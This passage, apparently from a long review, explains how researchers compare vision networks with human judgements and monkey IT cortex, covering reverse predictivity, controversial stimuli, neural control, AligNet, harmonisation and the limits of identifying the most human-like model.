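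*Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined to publish this criticism. As Bowers quotes the decision, the editors felt that Centaur's makers had acknowledged that it is not a theory and that nobody should expect it to reproduce extreme situations. But testing for a memory limit of about seven items is hardly extreme, since that limit is one of the best-known facts about human short-term memory. And as the critics argued, if Centaur is not a theory, its 159 wins are not evidence about how people think.

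Bowers thinks journals and conferences generally prefer studies that show similarities between networks and people. He reports that MindSet, a toolkit of controlled vision tests, was rejected three times and was criticized in one comment for not showing how to improve the models. MindSet is his own group's work, so other explanations for the rejections are possible. He also mentions progress, including a Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail.

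### Predicting a network from a brain

Neural predictivity measures how well a network's units predict the responses of neurons in the brain. Kohitij Kar's group (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) also measured how well neurons in IT cortex predict the responses of a network's units, which they call reverse predictivity.

The direction of prediction matters because a fitted mapping can give zero weight to network units that don't help predict the cell. Suppose a network has two units, one that responds to animals and one that responds to green backgrounds, and the recorded cell responds only to animals. A mapping from the network to the cell gives the background unit a weight of zero and predicts the cell perfectly. In the other direction, the cell predicts the animal unit but can't predict the background unit at all. The usual score is 100%, while the reverse score, averaged over the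 two units, is 50%.

Kar's group found that IT cells failed to predict many of the networks' units, whereas one monkey's IT cells could predict another's. Small samples alone can't explain the failure. An electrode array records only a tiny share of the cells in IT cortex, so a unit could be unpredictable just because the matching cells weren't recorded, but predictions between monkeys worked despite the same limitation.

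An unpredicted unit might have a counterpart elsewhere in the brain, for example in an earlier visual area. It may also be one of the peculiarities that Feather and colleagues found with metamers, or one of the units that responded to backgrounds in Linsley and colleagues' study. In any case, a network that explains half of the variation in IT cortex can contain a lot that IT cortex doesn't, and this doesn't lower the usual score.

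### Images on which models disagree

If two models give the same answer to every photograph, researchers need images on which the models disagree to find out which is more like a person. Ordinary handwritten digits don't help, because people and networks nearly always read them correctly. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte describes how researchers instead adjust an image's pixels until one network classifies it as a 3 and another as a 7, and then show it to people. He and his colleagues call such an image a controversial stimulus.

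A little arithmetic shows how much more such an image can reveal. If models A and B are equally plausible at the start, then after a person's answer:

chance that A is right = p(answer if A is right) ÷ [p(answer if A is right) + p(answer if B is right)]

For an ordinary image of a 3, A might predict that people will answer "3" with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.97. A person who answers "3" raises the chance that A is right from 50% to only 50.5%. For a controversial image, A might predict "3" with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. A person who answers "3" then raises the chance that A is right from 50% to 90%, and a second person who gives the same answer raises it to almost 99%.

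Golan, Prashant Raju and Kriegeskorte tried the method in 2020 with handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. Ordinary classifiers, which learn only to label images, predicted people's judgements less well than networks that also learn what images of each kind look like. The best model for digits contained a separate model of each digit and chose the digit whose model could best reproduce the picture. The best model for photographs learned both to label images and to model what they look like. No model fully explained people's judgements.

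The formula assumes that either A or B is right, but both may be wrong. The method ranks only the models that researchers have thought of, so even the best one could be far from human vision. The 2020 study partly dealt with this by letting people rate how likely each category was and indicate when none applied, which showed the gap between the best model and people. An August 2026 review by Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte, summarised in the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), connects the approach to the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment.

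### Using a network to control a nerve cell

If a network has captured what a cell responds to, researchers should be able to use it to design images that control the cell's activity. In 2019, as MIT News reported, MIT neuroscientists used a network to design images that produced very high activity in individual cells of the visual cortex. Prince and colleagues turned this idea into a test for comparing models.

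Researchers recorded from face-responsive parts of the IT cortex in two macaques. They fitted mappings to predict activity at each recording site from two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. Both versions predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. For each of the five most reliable sites, the researchers then took ten photographs and used each network to alter them in 11 steps, from a picture that should lower the site's activity to one that should raise it. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey the next day and correlated the predicted activity with the recorded activity.

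| | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second monkey | 0.711 | 0.308 |

The pictures suggest why, since the adversarially trained network strengthened the outlines of faces to raise a site's activity, while the ordinary one mostly altered local texture such as hair and fur. The team also made controversial images, for which one network predicted high activity and the other low. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the cells' activity.

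The study was small, with two networks and ten recording sites. In October 2026 the same group reported a larger comparison of leading models in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*. This time the target activity went far beyond the range that natural images produce. Again, models that had seemed equally good at prediction differed when they were used to control the cells.

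*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a good predictor can fail badly. Natural images vary a great deal in some features, such as broad outlines, and very little in others, such as the finest detail. If a feature hardly varies, a wrong weight on it in the fitted mapping hardly affects the predictions, so fitting does little to correct it.

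Suppose a cell responds only to a broad feature that typically varies by 10 units between photographs, and a fine feature typically varies by 0.1. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but fitting produces 1 and 5. On natural photographs this error changes the prediction by about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 10 for the broad feature, so the mapping still explains 99.75% of the variation.

Now the network has to raise the cell's activity. The most efficient way, according to its own weights, is to change the features in proportion to them, so it adds 1 unit of the broad feature and 5 of the fine one:

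predicted change = 1 × 1 + 5 × 5 = 26

actual change = 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 1

The cell's activity barely rises, and the picture now has 50 times the usual variation in fine detail. This matches the experiments, in which the networks that failed at control tended to add fine patterns that had little effect on the cells. The theory also explains why some of these networks could predict which images made by other networks would work. If a better model raises the broad feature by 10 and leaves the fine one unchanged, the faulty mapping correctly predicts a change of 10.

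Failure at control can therefore come from the mapping as well as from the network. The same network might do better with more images, less noisy recordings or a better method of fitting the mapping, so one failed attempt doesn't show that the network lacks the right features.

Success is more informative, and some networks do succeed. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes model-designed changes to natural images that shifted the activity of groups of IT cells towards patterns chosen in advance. The intended change was 2.6 times the unintended one for single images and 4.9 times after averaging over several images. The model had predicted a larger advantage, but a network that had only learned coincidental correlations in natural photographs would be unlikely to produce such targeted shifts at all.

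Adversarially trained networks did well on metamers and on the maps of important regions, and they also improved control over IT cells. All three tests go beyond measuring prediction on ordinary photographs. The results support the claim that these networks use features more like the brain's. They don't show that the brain computes those features in the same steps or learned them in a similar way.

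### Whether prediction brings understanding

Even a network that passed every such test would have millions of weights that nobody could read as a theory. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with four variables. Their equations predicted its shape and also explained it, by a fast flow of sodium into the cell followed by a slower flow of potassium out. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, an April 2026 essay in the neuroscience news outlet The Transmitter, Zador argues that artificial intelligence is separating prediction from explanation. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very accurately but gives scientists no explanation they can reason from.

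Networks are easier to experiment on than brains, because researchers can record every unit, change any weight and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Machine learning researchers now do this to find the circuits that produce a trained network's behavior. The Transmitter's *Trading places* observes that they have taken up explanation while neuroscientists, with Brain-Score and similar projects, have taken up prediction. Explaining a network would help to explain the brain only if the two worked alike, so this approach also depends on the stricter tests.

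The question has become more pressing because some teams now train networks directly on brain recordings, hoping that more data will keep improving them as it did language models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models in 2026, and that several well-funded teams are betting tens of millions of dollars on the approach. These networks should predict responses well, but because they are trained on the responses themselves, they give no reason why cells respond as they do. Yamins and colleagues' 2014 network at least suggested a reason for IT cells, which is that their responses help to recognise objects.

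On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. They discuss whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body. The clock example shows that prediction alone can't be enough for an explanation, but a good predictor can still provide hypotheses for experiments like the ones on IT cells. The question about the body applies to nearly every network in these comparisons, because they have no eyes or hands to move.

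## How networks are trained to match human judgements

Researchers can bring a network closer to people by training it on brain recordings or on human judgements. With human judgements, a network that picked the cat as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat learns to pick the starfish. The simplest methods change only how researchers compute similarity from the network's representations and leave its weights unchanged. Others adjust weights throughout the network.

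### Reweighting a frozen network

An early method, from *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), keeps the features of a trained network, meaning the numbers in its representation, and gives each one an adjustable weight:

similarity of two pictures = sum over features of (weight × first picture's value × second picture's value)

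Psychologists had long found it hard to estimate both the features behind people's judgements and the weight of each feature, even for simple pictures. If the features come from a network, only the weights need to be fitted.

Suppose a network has one feature for fur and one for a sandy background. The fox scores 1 on fur and 2 on sand, the starfish 0 and 1, and the cat 1 and 0. If both features have a weight of 1, the similarity is 2 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for cat and starfish, so the cat is the odd one out. Raising the weight on fur to 2 and lowering the weight on sand to 0.5, without changing the network, gives 1 for fox and starfish and 2 for fox and cat, so the starfish becomes the odd one out.

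The fitted mapping W that researchers use with the THINGS choices can also combine features, and this extra freedom can damage a representation for other purposes. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted W to CLIP with the ordinary penalty, which keeps all the entries of W small. Applying W left the nearest neighbour unchanged for only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

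THINGS triplets show randomly chosen objects, so people's choices mostly reflect broad groups such as animals and vehicles, and contain almost no information about which two spaniels look alike. The ordinary penalty shrinks any direction in the representation that doesn't help predict those choices, including the directions that separate one spaniel from another.

One remedy is to penalise W for departing from a transformation that changes nothing important. The identity table, with 1 on its diagonal and 0 everywhere else, leaves every representation as it was. Multiplying it by a number α only rescales everything. The new penalty is:

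penalty = sum of squared differences between W and α × identity table

The best α is the average of W's diagonal entries. If W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 in its other two entries, α is 2 and the penalty is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. If W has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, the penalty is 0, whereas the ordinary penalty would be 8. Avitan and Golan also used this penalty, and with it 73.7% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour.

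Muttenthaler and colleagues added a second safeguard and called the result the gLocal transform, for global and local. For each ImageNet picture, they turn its similarities to the other pictures into probabilities, once with the original representations and once with the transformed ones, and penalise any difference:

total loss = (1 − a) × misfit to human choices + a × change in neighbours + λ × penalty on W

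The settings a and λ control how much each part counts. This raised the share of preserved neighbours to 76.3% and barely reduced agreement with people. The table shows the effect on one version of CLIP. The third column gives its average accuracy at learning new categories from five examples each, and the last gives its score at detecting pictures that don't belong to a given category, where guessing would score 50%.

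| CLIP's representation | Agreement with THINGS choices | Learning from five examples | Detecting outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
| Fitted, ordinary penalty | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| Fitted, neighbours protected | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |

The protected version did best on tests that depended on broad groups. In one such test, a network learns a broad category from a few members and must then recognise members of subtypes it never saw. CLIP's accuracy on this test rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On collections of fine categories and textures, two other versions of CLIP lost up to about one percentage point.

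These gains depended on the human choices. When the team fitted the transformation to answers that people had not given, it either changed nothing or made performance much worse. After the fit to human choices, networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved on the broad-category tests but hardly at all on the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks never learned the concepts people use to organise objects, so a linear transformation could not bring them out.

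### AligNet's teacher and students

Changing such a network more deeply requires training its own weights, but THINGS, with 1,854 objects, is too small for that. Lampinen and Greff explain that powerful vision networks trained on so few pictures immediately overfit and forget many of their earlier skills. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, avoids this by fitting one teacher network to the human choices. The teacher then labels a much larger set of pictures for training other networks, called students.

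The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network that learned to match images with text. The team keeps its weights frozen and fits a matrix W of about 1.3 million entries on top, with the penalty that pulls W towards a scaled identity matrix. The fit also accounts for how uncertain people were about their choices. This can't be measured from a single recorded choice, so the team first estimated it from the whole set of choices with a statistical model called VICE, which gives each object an average score and a spread on every dimension. The program uses these to draw 50 sets of scores, computes the three odd-one-out probabilities for each set, and averages them.

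The team then adjusted W until the teacher's probabilities matched these estimates. The teacher's agreement with people on THINGS test triplets rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The team estimates the ceiling at 66.7%.

Next, the teacher processed ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and the team sorted the transformed representations into clusters with k-means, without using ImageNet's labels. K-means starts with a chosen number of cluster centres, assigns each picture to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats. The fit to human choices has already pulled broad groups together, so the clusters tend to follow those groups.

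The program then builds triplets by drawing two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Three pictures drawn at random would nearly always be unrelated, while this method usually produces a pair with something in common. The team made 10 million triplets because larger numbers did not improve results on later tasks. For each triplet, the teacher gives the probability that each picture is the odd one out.

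Finally, the team trained the student to produce the same probabilities from its own representations. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the teacher's probabilities and q₁, q₂ and q₃ the student's, the loss for one triplet is their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

loss = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ q₂) + p₃ ln(p₃ ÷ q₃)

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose the teacher's similarities are 2 for fox and cat, 1 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish, while the student's are 1, 2 and 0. Exponentials turn the teacher's similarities into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the student's into 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The loss is then:

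0.665 × ln(0.665 ÷ 0.245) + 0.245 × ln(0.245 ÷ 0.665) + 0.090 × ln(1) = 0.665 − 0.245 + 0 = 0.42

The slope of this loss with respect to each similarity is the student's probability minus the teacher's. It is −0.42 for fox and cat, so gradient descent raises their similarity, and +0.42 for fox and starfish, so it lowers theirs. The similarity of cat and starfish doesn't change, because the student's and teacher's probabilities already match. A plain "starfish" label would instead keep pushing the student towards certainty, even on triplets where people disagree. The example sets both temperatures to 1. In the actual training, the teacher's temperature was 1 and the student's was 100, so the student's raw similarities would have to be 100, 200 and 0 to give the same probabilities.

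A penalty keeps the student from drifting too far from what it already knew:

total loss = average triplet loss + λ × sum of squared changes in the student's weights

According to *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), a statement from MPI CBS, a Max Planck institute that took part in the work, this training needs several orders of magnitude less computation than training a network from scratch.

### What AligNet changed

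The students were vision transformers that had learned from labels, captions or images alone. All of them came to agree with people much better. On the coarse triplets of the Levels dataset, which show three unrelated things, their accuracy rose to between 65.7% and 68.6%. The team tested two partial versions of the method. In one, the students copied the teacher as it was before being fitted to human choices. In the other, the team froze the students' weights and only fitted a linear transformation to the human data.

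| Student | Before | Copying the unfitted teacher | Linear fit only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L (labels) | 35.5% | 57.8% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| ViT-B (labels) | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| CapPa (captions) | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP (images and text) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |
| DINOv1 (no labels) | 52.4% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |

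Much of the improvement in networks trained on labels came from copying a better network, the unfitted teacher. ViT-B gained 20 points this way and another 12 from the human data. DINOv2 was already closer to people than the unfitted teacher and got worse by copying it. For SigLIP and CapPa, the linear fit did as well as the full method, so their representations already contained the broad groups in a form that a linear transformation could bring out. The label-trained networks needed more than a linear transformation, as the earlier results with linear fits had suggested.

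AligNet also brought the networks' scores closer together. On coarse triplets, ViT-L was the worst of the students before this training and the best afterwards, and the best and worst students finished only three points apart. On triplets with two pictures from one category and one from another, all the students finished between 93% and 94%.

The human data contained little information about fine distinctions, yet six of the seven students also improved on triplets from a single category, while the seventh, DINOv1, stayed the same. On an older set of similarity ratings, the students improved for animals and cars but not clearly for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because animals and vehicles are more common in THINGS.

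The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. On coarse triplets, it had barely correlated with people's response times, but after training the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.51. This is higher than the correlation between response times and disagreement among people, probably because five answers per triplet give only a crude measure of the triplet's difficulty.

Inside the networks, pictures of the same kind of thing moved closer together, and pictures from different broad groups moved apart. In ViT-B, for example, pictures of lizards moved away from those of plants and fruit and closer to those of other animals. The team also collected new judgements on cases where an AligNet student disagreed with a student that had copied the unfitted teacher. Every participant agreed with the AligNet student more often than with the other.

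Human-like similarities also helped with ordinary recognition tasks. In one-shot classification, a network sees one labelled example of each category and then sorts new pictures. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases (four networks, each tested on ten collections of pictures). The biggest improvement was on pet breeds, where DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. Students also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every student became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points. MPI CBS describes the gains as consistent, which slightly overstates them because eight of the one-shot cases showed no improvement.

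Muttenthaler and colleagues name three limits. Their networks give two pictures the same similarity whatever the context, people's judgements may differ systematically between individuals and cultures, and human judgement has flaws that a technical system would do better not to copy. The method also has a built-in limit, because the student networks learn from a teacher that still falls about five points short of the ceiling on THINGS, so they can pick up its mistakes along with people's preferences.

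### Similarity that depends on context

People may group a picture of a horse-drawn cart with one of a dog, because both contain an animal, or with one of a canoe, because both show something to travel in. Their choice depends on what else they have in mind. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) built a model in which a fourth picture sets the context.

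The data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers took the central picture as the context and combined the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones, giving six triplets per trial. In each triplet, the rejected picture counts as the odd one out.

The model first applies an ordinary linear fit to the three pictures' representations. A small added layer then turns the context picture's representation into a table of weights, A, which changes how much each direction counts:

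similarity of pictures i and j in context c = (representation of i) × A(c) × (representation of j)

Suppose objects are scored on two features, animal and vehicle. The dog scores 1 and 0, the canoe 0 and 1, and the cart 0.6 and 0.8. Without context, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight of the animal feature and halves that of the vehicle feature, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out. People also chose the canoe when the context was a deer.

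| Network | No fit | Fixed linear fit | Fit that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |

Adding context raised every network's score by seven to ten points, including networks already trained with AligNet. With context, earlier AligNet training made almost no difference to SigLIP's score but still improved ViT's.

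The way Born and colleagues built the triplets may make the model look more accurate than it is. The two pictures that belong together are always the two that a person found most similar to the context picture. A network could therefore find the odd one out by picking the picture least like the context, without judging how the other two relate to each other, and the formula allows this. Born and colleagues also point out that their triplets assume the two chosen pictures resemble each other, though they never asked participants whether this was so. Someone might match a cart with both a horse and a wheel, although a horse looks nothing like a wheel. The model also leaves out other kinds of context, such as a person's goals and what they have just seen.

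### Teaching language models the reason for a choice

Multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which accept pictures as well as text, can do the odd-one-out task in words, so researchers can train them on written answers. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to teach such models both what people choose and why. They started from the 66 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues had derived from the THINGS choices.

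To find the main reason for a choice, the program deletes one dimension at a time and measures how much the probability of that choice changes. Suppose fox and cat have a similarity of 2, with 1.5 from being furry and 0.5 from having a long tail, while fox and starfish have a similarity of 1, all from a reddish colour. The starfish is then the odd one out with probability 0.67. Deleting "furry" lowers that to 0.31, while deleting either of the other two dimensions changes it by only about 0.12, so the program records "furry" as the reason.

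A separate language model then wrote a short explanation based on that dimension, and the researchers trained the multimodal model to produce the explanation followed by the answer. They mixed 80,000 triplets with about 229,000 examples of other tasks, such as captioning and spotting differences between pictures, so that the model would keep its general abilities.

They tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, on more than 450,000 other THINGS triplets. The table compares the trained models with the original ones, which either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

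| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

All three trained models fell well short of the ceiling, which E and colleagues put at 68.7%. The largest gained less than a percentage point over step-by-step reasoning, which E and colleagues attribute to larger models having matched people more closely before this training. They attribute the common limit of about 57% to their use of a single dimension per choice and only 2% of the available triplets. Centaur, the language model trained on people's responses in psychology experiments, scored 52.0%.

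Training worked better than instructions. When the researchers told the untrained 4B model which dimension had driven the human choice, its accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. When they described all 66 dimensions to it, its accuracy was 52.7%.

It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. A stronger model graded a sample of them, rating 93% as relying on the assigned dimension but only 73% as factually correct and 70% as logically valid. Training on explanations from a different language model gave nearly the same result, 56.5%. E and colleagues argue that every explanation still points the model towards a dimension that people use. But the trained models might have improved mainly from seeing 80,000 human-like answers.

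The effect on general ability was mixed. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, the three models improved by 3.1 to 4.3 points. On MMBench, a broader test of understanding images, they lost 1.6, 0.05 and 3.6 points, with the largest loss in the largest model. The researchers call this a slight "alignment tax". Most of the training examples had nothing to do with similarity, so they could have caused part of either change.

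The team also compared the models' similarity structures with brain scans of four people who had viewed photographs of natural scenes, and found a closer match after training. Their brain maps make the improvement look more uniform than it was, because the program that drew them replaced every decrease with a value near zero. E and colleagues justify this by saying the decreases were tiny.

### Training a network to use the regions people mark

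Similarity judgements show how people group things but not which parts of a picture they use to recognise them. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) instead trained networks on ClickMe maps, which mark the regions people consider important in nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures.

During training, the program computes the network's own map of important pixels for each picture. It compares the two maps at several levels of blur, so the network isn't punished for being a few pixels off. At each level, it rescales both maps to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keeps only the positive values, which mark the most important regions. The mismatch between the maps is then added to the ordinary loss:

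total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × mismatch between the maps + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

Suppose a picture of a dog has four regions: face, body, grass and watermark. Their values in the human map are 3, 1, 0 and 0. After rescaling, only the face is positive, at 1.63. If the network's values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, only the watermark is positive after rescaling, and the mismatch is √(1.63² + 1.63²), or about 2.3. If the network's values are 30, 10, 0 and 0, the mismatch is 0, because rescaling removes the difference in overall strength.

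Fel and colleagues call this method harmonisation. For pictures without a human map, the network trains only on the classification loss. The researchers scored each network by correlating its maps with people's and dividing the result by the correlation between two halves of the human participants (0.66). None of 84 ordinary networks scored above 38%. Harmonisation raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and made it 4% more accurate on ImageNet. EfficientNetB0, a small convolutional network, also agreed with people much better, but its accuracy hardly improved. So harmonisation did not reduce these networks' accuracy, at least on the kind of photographs they had trained on.

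Harmonisation also affected performance on a task that was not part of the training. In a separate experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, while seeing between 1% and 100% of its important regions. As more of these regions became visible, the harmonised transformer's accuracy improved at a rate closer to the human rate than an ordinary transformer's did.

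Harmonised networks also predict responses in IT cortex better. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues harmonised six networks and compared them with the 135 ordinary ones they had tested on recordings from two monkeys. In all three sets of recordings, the harmonised networks predicted the cells' responses significantly better than the best ordinary network, although their weights were not trained on the monkeys' data. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues reported that harmonised networks also respond more like people to adversarial changes in pictures.

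The choice of cells may have favoured harmonisation. The electrodes were in areas that respond strongly to faces, and people playing the marking games tend to select animals' faces. Training a network to rely on faces could therefore improve its match to these areas more than its match to the rest of IT cortex. Fel and colleagues lacked the resources to test harmonisation on networks as large as CLIP, and they expect that such networks might need many more marked pictures.

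## Whether matching human judgements makes a network a better model

After alignment training, a network shown a fox, a starfish and a cat picks the starfish as the odd one out, as most people do. The training makes it better at predicting people's choices. But it may still reach its own choices by different steps than people do, and it learned to make them in a different way from a child.

### Predictions beyond the training data

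The best argument for alignment training is that its effects extend beyond the judgements it uses. AligNet draws on people's answers to triplets of the 1,854 THINGS objects, but the networks it trained also agreed better with people about photographs that the THINGS participants never saw. They predicted which triplets people answer slowly, although the training used no response times. They also came closer to people's judgements in other tasks, such as rating pictures for similarity or arranging them on a screen. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that one network's correlation with people in the arrangement task rose 14-fold. This is less dramatic than it sounds. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the network must have started at about 0.07 or lower.

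Harmonisation gave a similar result, since networks trained to rely on the regions people mark also predicted cells in monkeys' IT cortex better.

A network that had memorised people's answers could not do any of this, so the aligned network must have picked up something general that people also rely on in other tasks, such as the division between living and non-living things. This is some evidence that its representations are more like people's, which bears on how the network works as well as on how well it predicts human judgements.

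AligNet is also a counterexample to some critics' claim that networks can't organise concepts into a hierarchy. Muttenthaler and colleagues built no hierarchy into their student networks, yet the students' representations came to follow one. The training triplets helped a good deal, because they were based on clusters that already followed broad groups such as animals, but the result still shows that networks can represent a hierarchy.

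### Building the answer in

The main objection is that alignment trains a network on people's choices, which are what a model of human similarity ought to explain. Before alignment, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels placed lizards near plants. That failure suggested that learning 1,000 narrow categories is not enough to make a learner group things as people do. After alignment, the network places lizards near other animals because it was trained to match people's choices, so it doesn't explain why people group lizards with dogs.

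Mehta and Bonner's coarse labels are more informative, because they brought networks closer to people without any training on similarity judgements.

A defender of alignment training could reply that children also learn from other people. A parent who calls both a lizard and a dog "animals" passes on a human grouping. Hearing such words may well be part of the explanation, but testing that hypothesis means training a network on the words a child hears, not on millions of choices by adults who already have the groups.

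Alignment training also removes differences between networks that researchers may want to compare. AligNet's student networks had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone, so each represented a separate hypothesis about how a visual system could learn. Their similarity structures were unlike one another before alignment and much more alike afterwards. Their final scores therefore provide little evidence about which kind of learning had brought a network closest to people before alignment.

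Fitted mappings raise the same problem in a form that researchers can test.

### Twenty networks and a known answer

When researchers fit mappings from several networks to people's choices, they usually take the network with the best score on new material as the most human-like. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows which network, if any, is right about people. Avitan and Golan got around this by replacing the people with a network, so that they knew the right answer in advance. They worked in five steps:

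1. They took 20 vision networks of varied design and training, and fitted a full table of weights, W, from each one to 4.5 million THINGS choices.
2. They adjusted each fitted network's temperature so that its simulated answers varied as much as people's do.
3. They picked one network as the source and drew a single answer to each triplet from its probabilities, as if a different participant had judged each one.
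4. They fitted all 20 networks to these synthetic answers from scratch, including the source, and tested them on pictures left out of the fitting.
5. They checked whether the source had the highest score. If it did, the method had found the right network.

They did this 30 times with each of the 20 networks as the source, for a total of 600 simulated experiments, and repeated the procedure at 18 dataset sizes. Picking a network at random would be right 5% of the time.

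The source network was correctly identified less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it was identified less than 80% of the time, so a researcher with one of the largest behavioural datasets in psychology would pick the wrong network in more than one experiment in five.

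The mistakes were systematic. One version of CLIP often ranked first when another network had produced the data. Four of the 20 networks ranked, on average, worse than second at predicting their own answers.

Avitan and Golan then added ten more networks, and the success rate levelled off at about 70%. They also tried the easier problem of identifying whether the source had been trained with labels, without labels, or on images paired with text. Even with 4.2 million triplets, the winning network had the same kind of training as the source only 73.7% of the time, and the same kind of architecture, convolutional or transformer, 70.3% of the time. These are the distinctions that vision scientists most want to draw from such comparisons.

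Real experiments are harder than the simulations in that no candidate network is a human visual system, whereas the simulations always included the right answer among the candidates.

### Why the right network can lose

Some networks have longer representations, and so more weights to fit, but this doesn't seem to explain why a network can be worse than a rival at predicting its own answers. When Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its 500 most important directions, which gave each the same number of weights, the success rate didn't improve.

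They traced the problem mainly to how far the fitting moves each network. Suppose two networks both represent fur and sandy backgrounds, but in different proportions. Each pair of numbers gives a picture's score on fur and then on sand:

| | Fox | Cat | Starfish | Fox–cat similarity | Fox–starfish similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Network B | 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 9 | 1 |

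Network A picks the cat as the odd one out, and network B picks the starfish, as people do. If a mapping fitted from A to human choices triples A's fur scores and divides its sand scores by three, A's representation becomes identical to B's.

When the fitted version of A produces synthetic answers, they resemble B's. Both networks are then fitted to these answers, starting again from their original representations. B already predicts the answers well and hardly has to change. A has to make the same large change a second time, with noisier data and a penalty on the size of the change. B can therefore fit the answers better than A, even though A produced them.

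Avitan and Golan found this pattern among the real networks. They looked for properties that predicted the gap in accuracy between the source and each rival. The gap was smaller when fitting had changed the source's similarity structure a lot, and larger when fitting had changed the rival's a lot. Networks such as EfficientNet-B7 and NASNet Large, which started far from the human structure, often weren't the most accurate models of their own data. The version of CLIP that came out as the most accurate too often had started close to the human structure.

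The other factor is effective dimensionality, which measures how many directions account for most of a representation's variation. Sources whose fitted representations varied along many directions were harder to identify. One likely reason is that a representation with more directions takes more data to reconstruct from single, noisy choices, but the analysis shows only a statistical link.

### Accuracy against identifiability

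An obvious remedy is to give the mapping less freedom, and Avitan and Golan tried four levels of it. For a representation of 1,000 features, the first level leaves the network's similarities unchanged and has no adjustable weights. The second gives each feature one weight, for a total of 1,000. The third combines the features into ten new ones, which takes 10,000 weights, and the last allows the full table of one million.

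Each increase in freedom improved the average prediction of people's choices but made it harder to tell which network had produced a set of synthetic answers. With the full table, several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who chose the most accurate method would therefore learn the least about which network is right.

Some fitting is still needed, because even a network that worked much as people do would be unlikely to weight every feature exactly as they do. People also differ from one another, so a model of one person might need adjustment to fit another.

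Avitan and Golan's percentages apply to their particular networks and to the odd-one-out task. They expect the problem to get worse with more candidates, but say their simulations can't show how severe it is for brain data.

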